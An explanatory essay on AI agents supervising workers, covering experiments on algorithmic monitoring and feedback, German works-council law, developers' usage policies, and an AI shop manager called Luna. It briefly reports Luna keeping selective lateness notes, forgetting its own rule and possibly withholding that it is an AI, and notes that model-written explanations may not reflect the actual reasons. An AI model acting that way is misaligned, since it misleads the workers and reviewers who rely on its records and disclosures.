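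In the first study, 107 people recalled a time when either a person or an algorithm had monitored them. Those who recalled an algorithm reported less autonomy and a stronger wish to resist. In the next two studies, with 157 and 117 people, participants came up with ideas for a theme park during a video call while a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" watched. Partway through, the monitor told them that they were not producing enough ideas. Both groups received the same criticism, but participants who believed it came from an AI went on to produce fewer ideas than those who believed it came from a person. In one of these experiments, more than 30% of the participants in the AI group criticised the monitoring, compared with about 7% of those whom a person had watched.

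In the last study, 814 people imagined working in a call centre where a person or an AI analysed some of their calls. They again expected less autonomy under the AI and were more inclined to resist it. The difference shrank when the analysis was used only to help them improve. That supports agreements that allow scores to be used only for coaching, though the survey of 29 German organisations showed no such benefit among people who were actually monitored.

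The drop in ideas is the most useful of these results because it measures behavior rather than what people said. But the sessions were short, and nobody's wage depended on them. In the games about the hidden costs of control, people resented control most when they lost nothing by acting on their resentment.

Other experiments point the other way. In *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (2021), Raveendhran and Fast found in five studies that people accepted tracking of their behaviour more readily when technology alone did it than when humans did. They worried less about being judged negatively, and so felt freer. The two papers can be reconciled, because Schlund and Zitek's AI told people that they were doing badly, which removed the comfort of a machine that doesn't judge. An AI that scores every call and ranks the handlers is more like Schlund and Zitek's than like a step counter.

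The slider experiment by Dorner and Fellner-Röhling gave only weak evidence that people respond differently to control by a person and control by an algorithm.

### Assigning work and giving feedback

Reactions also depend on which part of a manager's job the software does. In *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (Lee, 2018), people read about a decision made by either an algorithm or a human manager. They found the two about equally fair when the decision was about assigning tasks or drawing up schedules. When it was about hiring or evaluating staff, they trusted the algorithm less and thought it less fair, because they doubted that it could judge people.

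A field experiment in a warehouse of the Chinese company Alibaba found that workers can prefer to get their assignments from a machine. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes how, for 15 days, a randomly chosen half of the workers who collect goods for orders got their lists from a machine and the other half from a person. The rule for distributing the lists was the same, but workers thought the machine's assignments much fairer and picked about 16 to 18% more efficiently. One possible reason is that a person who hands out lists could save the easy ones for friends. The Amazon workers whom Cheon and Erickson interviewed relied on good relations with managers to keep their records accurate, so they would probably also see the appeal of machine assignment.

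Luna both scheduled staff and judged them. Based on Lee's findings, staff would probably accept its schedules more readily than its judgments about whether they deserve to keep their jobs.

The closest test of AI feedback at work comes from a financial technology company whose employees phoned customers. Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, randomly varied whether an AI or a human manager produced an employee's feedback, and which of the two the employee was told it came from. AI-produced feedback raised performance by 12.9% compared with managers' feedback. Telling employees that their feedback came from an AI lowered performance by 5.4%, and the loss was larger among newer staff.

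If the two effects multiply, an employer that uses the AI and admits it still gains about 7% (1.129 × 0.946 ≈ 1.07). An employer that hides the AI gains more, which gives it a reason to deceive its staff. Deception could harm the employer once staff found out, but this kind of experiment cannot measure that harm. The 15 days in the warehouse were also too short to show whether the gain lasts. The hospital badges raised hand-washing for nearly two years before the gains began to shrink.

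### Kind words and bad orders

A supervisor also has to respond to people who are ill, grieving or discouraged. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak found that AI-written messages made recipients feel more heard than human-written ones. The advantage shrank when recipients learned that an AI had written the messages. Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, used AI-written replies throughout and changed only the label. Across nine studies with 6,282 people, participants rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had sent them.

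People may discount sympathy from an AI because offering it takes the AI no effort. When a manager spends ten minutes writing to an employee whose father has died, the employee can see that someone thought the message was worth the time. However, the participants in these studies were not writing to their boss, and a supervisor's sympathy matters partly because it can lead to practical help, such as a week off. Luna and Mona granted every request for leave, and their staff may have valued that more than any message.

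People also seem less willing to do wrong when an AI tells them to. *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2024) reports four experiments with 1,701 people, who consistently resisted unethical instructions more when an AI gave them, including when real money was at stake. This was partly because they attributed less of a mind to the AI. Such resistance is an advantage of AI supervisors if their orders are sometimes bad, as Luna's seven-day schedule may have been. But the participants had little to lose by refusing, unlike an employee who needs the wage and knows that the same agent will decide whether to recommend their dismissal.

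## What the evidence and the law imply for AI supervisors

The surveys count supervising and monitoring separately, but an AI supervisor does both at once. It has only what reaches it as data, such as messages, calls, camera images, till records and shift plans, so it cannot manage people without processing a record of them. A human supervisor who walks through a shop sees who is tired and who is helping a colleague, but has forgotten most of it by evening. If an employee writes to an AI supervisor that they will be late because their child is ill, the agent can retrieve the message months later.

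### Consent for almost the whole system

The German rulings on monitoring devices concerned simpler technology, so applying them to an AI supervisor is an inference, though a fairly safe one. An AI supervisor can plainly monitor staff, and the exception for a manager who personally checks a travel claim would hardly ever apply, because the AI does all such checking by machine. Even Südwesttextil, which wants a narrower veto, accepts that number 6 covers AI that could in theory monitor staff. Only functions that use no employee data, such as ordering stock, would clearly fall outside it.

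Section 87(1) also gives the council a say over rules of conduct, the distribution of working hours and leave. Luna, the agent that runs the San Francisco shop, wrote staff rules, drew up shifts and granted time off. In a German shop with a works council, the employer would have needed the council's consent to nearly all of this. A sensible agreement would set limits in advance, such as requiring the agent to publish shifts two weeks ahead and never schedule anyone for more than five days in a row. Within those limits, the agent could act immediately. Framework agreements can set such rules for all of an employer's AI systems, and IG Metall has published a guide to them.

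The law firm CMS's *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI* advises employers to work out, before negotiating, whether and how the AI makes it possible to monitor conduct or performance. A time clock allows few kinds of monitoring. A language model that reads staff messages could rank the senders, guess their mood or infer that one of them is ill, even if nobody asked it to. A list of permitted functions would therefore always lag behind what the model can do. It is safer to limit what the agent can access, since an agent without access to the cameras, for example, cannot judge what they show.

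By the logic of the 1984 ruling on technicians' reports, an update that lets the agent analyse voices would probably need new consent from the works council. It is less clear whether the employer would need consent to replace the underlying model without changing the agent's functions. The employer could argue that nothing has changed, and the council could argue that its members have a different supervisor. The replays of the Luna case support the council on the facts. The law helps it less, because number 6 is about what a device can monitor and has little to do with how harshly the device judges workers.

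An agreement could use a test to decide when a model update needs the works council's consent. The employer runs the old and new models on the same 200 past cases, with names removed, ten times each because the answers vary. If the recommendations hardly differ, the update goes live. If the new model recommends a warning in, say, 45% of runs, up from 30% with the old one, the council has to agree first. The employer must compare the results case by case, since two models can both recommend warnings 30% of the time but for different people.

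### Fewer managers, more distant councils

Under German law, however, a delivery area without its own management cannot elect its own works council. An employer that replaces a shop's manager with software may therefore also remove the council that could have objected to the software. The Bundesarbeitsgericht's reasoning makes this likely, since the court held that codetermination is exercised over managerial power and needs at least a minimum of it.

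There is a strong argument that replacing a shop's manager with AI removes the shop's own works council, but only a weak one that it leaves the staff without representation. Lieferando's lawyers, Kliemt (2026), acknowledge that its couriers can still vote with the hub cities. Some human authority must also remain, because German law requires a signed paper notice of dismissal. Simmons & Simmons reads the lower courts' decisions as treating apps and AI as aids that do not replace management. On that reading, removing a shop manager moves the authority up to whoever controls the software, and the shop's staff vote for a council at that level.

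Suppose a chain has 20 shops far from its head office, each with 30 employees and a manager who directs them. Each shop can elect a council of three, for 60 members in total. If an AI supervisor replaces the managers and one central office keeps the authority, the 600 employees elect a single council of 11. Two of the 11 could do council work full time, so the new council might understand the software better than 20 small ones. But at least nine shops would have no member on it. Even with 20 separate councils, the general works council would have negotiated a company-wide AI system, so the shops would mainly lose council members who work there and see how the AI supervisor treats their colleagues.

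An existing council can act before the managers go. The Hugo-Sinzheimer-Institut's *BR-Rechte beim Personalmanagement mit KI* (2025) lists its right to information about personnel planning, and Section 111 of the Act requires companies with more than 20 employees to negotiate with the council over fundamental changes to how an establishment is organised. Replacing every manager would probably qualify, although the council could not prevent it. Staff could also still hold an election. Even if they misjudged what counts as an establishment, the result stands unless the employer, a union or three voters challenge it within two weeks, and an employer who wanted no council would do so.

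The worrying case is a company that directs its German sites from abroad through software, with nobody in Germany exercising authority over them. The Lieferando rulings did not deal with this situation.

### Who answers for the agent

An AI agent cannot sign an employment contract, owe wages or be sued. Andon Labs was the legal employer of Luna's staff, so the company was responsible if Luna's seven-day schedule broke the law. The works council also needs a person to deal with, because an agent could attend a meeting and answer questions about its records but could not bind the company. That person should be able to explain the agent's instructions and have the power to change them. A personnel manager whose firm bought the system from a vendor may be able to do neither, so the council should have the agreement name someone who can do both.

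Workers may not know whom to approach. For *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, Kumar and Narayanan (2026) interviewed 16 Indian gig workers and 21 other people involved in the industry. The workers got their orders and pay through an app but believed that people were making the decisions. They used the chat support more than any other feature, but it handled penalties and closed accounts poorly, and they wanted a person to take over within a fixed time. The sample is small, but the complaint resembles that of the Uber drivers.

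A reviewer also depends on what the agent chose to record. Suppose two employees have each been late ten times, but the agent noted nine of the first one's late arrivals and only three of the second's, perhaps because an early complaint led it to check the first more often. A manager reading the file will think the first employee was late three times as often, even though every note is true. Such gaps do happen, as Luna's patchy notes on lateness show.

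The manager could find the gap by comparing the notes with a source that the agent did not select, such as the times the till was opened. But keeping every raw record for this purpose is the kind of complete monitoring that the Federal Labour Court rejected in 2017. One compromise is to delete the raw data after a few weeks and, until then, let the employer open it only when a worker contests a decision.

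The file should also include what managers told the agent. If it left out Andon Labs' leading question about the late employee, a reviewer or a court could mistake Luna's recommendation for an independent opinion.

### Coach, adviser or boss

An AI system could report only to the worker, advise a human manager, or make decisions that a person reviews later. The evidence on these designs comes from different jobs and countries, so a trial of all three in one company would give better evidence than the comparison that follows.

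Deutsche Telekom's call handlers, who control access to their own figures, work under something close to the first design. The Erlangen study of imagined workplaces suggests that people would find this design less worrying. It also removes the commitment problem if the employer has no technical means of seeing the scores. Under the reasoning of the Hamburg ruling on private ChatGPT accounts, it might not need the works council's consent. Consent would be necessary if the vendor could later open the scores to managers.

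However, a private coach does nothing about people who do not want to improve. It would not have stopped the thefts in the American restaurants or got the shop in San Francisco opened on time. Judging by the German survey of 29 organisations, coaching may not spare workers stress either. The Indian jacket makers slowed down even though nobody acted on their counts.

The best results come from software that informs a person, as in the American restaurants and the AI job interviews. These were narrow tasks, though. The design also depends on a manager who checks the software's output carefully and fairly, but studies have found managers who approve everything or overrule the software out of favouritism.

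Letting the AI decide works well when mistakes are small and easy to correct, as with work assignments in Alibaba's warehouse. Discipline is different, because later review corrects only the errors that someone contests. Suppose an AI supervisor issues 1,000 warnings, 50 of them unjustified, and a careful reviewer recognises four in five of the unjustified ones. Suppose 40% of the wrongly warned workers and 10% of the others contest their warnings.

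| | Review before every warning | Review only if the worker objects |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings to review | 1,000 | 115 |
| Unjustified warnings corrected | 40 of 50 | 16 of 50 |
| Reviews per correction | 25 | About 7 |

Later review takes little work because workers know better than anyone which warnings are wrong. But it leaves 34 unjustified warnings in place, compared with ten under the first method, and the workers who don't object are probably those with most to fear, such as new staff on probation. The reduced work may justify this for a swapped shift, but not for a dismissal, because the worker loses the wage while waiting for the review.

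### Whether software could be the better boss

The case for AI supervisors starts from the faults of human ones. Amazon workers said that good relations with a manager helped to keep their records accurate. Software has no friends to favour and doesn't resent employees who complain. An employer can also test it by submitting the same lateness record a hundred times under a German name and a hundred times under a Turkish one and comparing the recommendations, which no human manager would put up with. An AI agent's messages and notes can all be kept and shown to a worker who wants to challenge them, whereas a human boss's reasons are often lost.

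Consistency makes a wrong judgment more harmful because the same error reaches everyone. If 5% of the managers in a chain of 400 shops mark down people with a certain accent, the staff of 20 shops are affected, whereas one model with the same bias affects the staff of all 400. Those who leave may also meet the same model at their next employer. The employer can correct a model once for everybody, instead of correcting 20 managers separately, but only if someone finds the fault. Luna was not even consistent, since it forgot its own rule for weeks.

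An AI supervisor without a temper can still treat a worker as if it held a grudge. If it once noted that someone is "unreliable" and retrieves that note before each decision, that person starts every week at a disadvantage. Deleting old notes helps, but then the complete record praised above can't be kept indefinitely.

The record is also only as useful as the explanations in it. When a language model is asked why it recommended a warning, it writes a new piece of text, which may not describe what produced the recommendation. If the stated reason is three late arrivals, a reviewer can test it by removing them from the file and running the case 20 more times. If the agent still recommends a warning in 18 of those runs, lateness was not the reason. Few people could test a human boss this way, and this is perhaps the best argument for software supervisors, but workers benefit only where someone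 on their side is allowed to request the test.

### What the developers' rules say

Model developers also restrict what employers may do with their models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* treats employment as a high-risk area and has been in force since 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect eight days later, and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* contains similar rules.

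| Developer | Decisions about workers | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A qualified person must review recommendations on hiring, shifts, pay, evaluation or dismissal, and be able to change them, before anyone acts on them | No tracking of people's location, communications or online activity without their consent |
| OpenAI | No automation of high-stakes actions in employment without human review | No monitoring or profiling with people's private or sensitive information unless they authorise it |
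| Google | No automated decisions that materially harm people's rights at work without human supervision | No tracking or monitoring of people without their consent |

Read literally, Anthropic's policy rules out most of what Luna did alone, because setting shifts and changing pay are both on its list of decisions that need human review. Some favourable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim, are exempt, but none of the exemptions covers employment, so even a pay rise requires a person. The policy is also stricter than its predecessor. Under Anthropic's 2025 *Usage Policy Update*, the high-risk requirements applied to outputs for consumers and not to dealings between businesses, which probably excluded much internal personnel software.

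Anthropic's new rules do not apply when the model follows a fixed rule and exercises no judgment about the individual. Under them, an employer could therefore decide that three late arrivals mean dismissal and have the agent apply this without review. Article 22 of the GDPR would still restrict this in Europe.

OpenAI forbids inferring emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons, and Anthropic has a similar ban that also applies outside workplaces. Both bans appear to cover sentiment scores taken from a transcript, which the EU's AI Act permits, because neither ban is limited to faces and voices. A British call centre that bases bonuses on such scores would break OpenAI's or Anthropic's rules if its vendor used that company's models.

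The monitoring clauses are harder to apply because they depend heavily on what counts as consent. An employee who signs a contract that mentions monitoring has agreed to it in some sense, and a works council's agreement is not the consent of each individual. For example, Anthropic's policy allows aggregated or anonymised analysis, which covers its own Smart Reports when names are hidden, but once a customer switches names on, it is not obvious that the staff have consented.

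None of this gives workers an enforceable right. A usage policy is a contract term between the developer and its customer, and the usual sanction is to restrict or close the customer's account. The developer has to notice the breach first, which it cannot do if the employer runs an open model on its own servers. OpenAI may also grant exceptions to particular partners. The policies are most useful as a standard that a works council or a customer can quote to a vendor.

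### What the agent itself could be built to do

Some protections could be built into the agent, such as telling people at the start that it is an AI. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, as quoted in thezvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, forbids them from denying this to a user who sincerely asks, but that rule alone would have let Luna stay silent until applicants asked. The usage policy goes further and requires disclosure at the start of a chat with "external users" and to anyone the AI has helped make a decision about. An employee who chats with the agent about a shift is not obviously an external user. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that it does not fully fit some specialised models, so a council should ask which model the employer has bought.

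The employer can limit the agent to the data needed for the agreed purpose by controlling which systems it can open, which is more reliable than telling it not to look at other data. Likewise, an agent that cannot end a contract or lock someone out of the staff account has to pass dismissals to a person. Kumar and Narayanan recommend a similar division, in which algorithms allocate work and a person can explain and overrule the important decisions. They also want workers to help design and audit the systems, and to have a legal right to an explanation and to human review.

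Unlawful orders are the most difficult item, though ordinary software can easily catch some of them. German law generally requires 11 hours of rest between two working days, and a program can find every violation by comparing the end of one shift with the start of the next, without relying on the model's judgment. A check this simple can't determine whether an order to watch one employee more closely is retaliation for a complaint.

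In such cases, much depends on whose instructions the model gives weight to. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that runs from OpenAI's rules through developers to users, and says that the company does not want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* names Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and end users as the sources of such instructions. An employer would normally be the developer or the business. A worker who types a question to the agent would probably count as a user, but one it only observes by camera has none of these roles and gives it no instructions. This is an inference from how the companies describe the roles, and both documents contain other rules that protect third parties.

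An agent that suspects an order is illegal could decline it, tell a named person in the company why, and record the order and the reason in a log that the works council may read. If it instead reported every suspected breach to the authorities, it would make false accusations, given how often Luna got simple facts wrong. The council must already check that the employer obeys the laws protecting employees, and the log would show it orders that it now learns about only if a manager discloses them. Employers would dislike this, but they need the council's consent to introduce the agent, so the council could make the log a condition.
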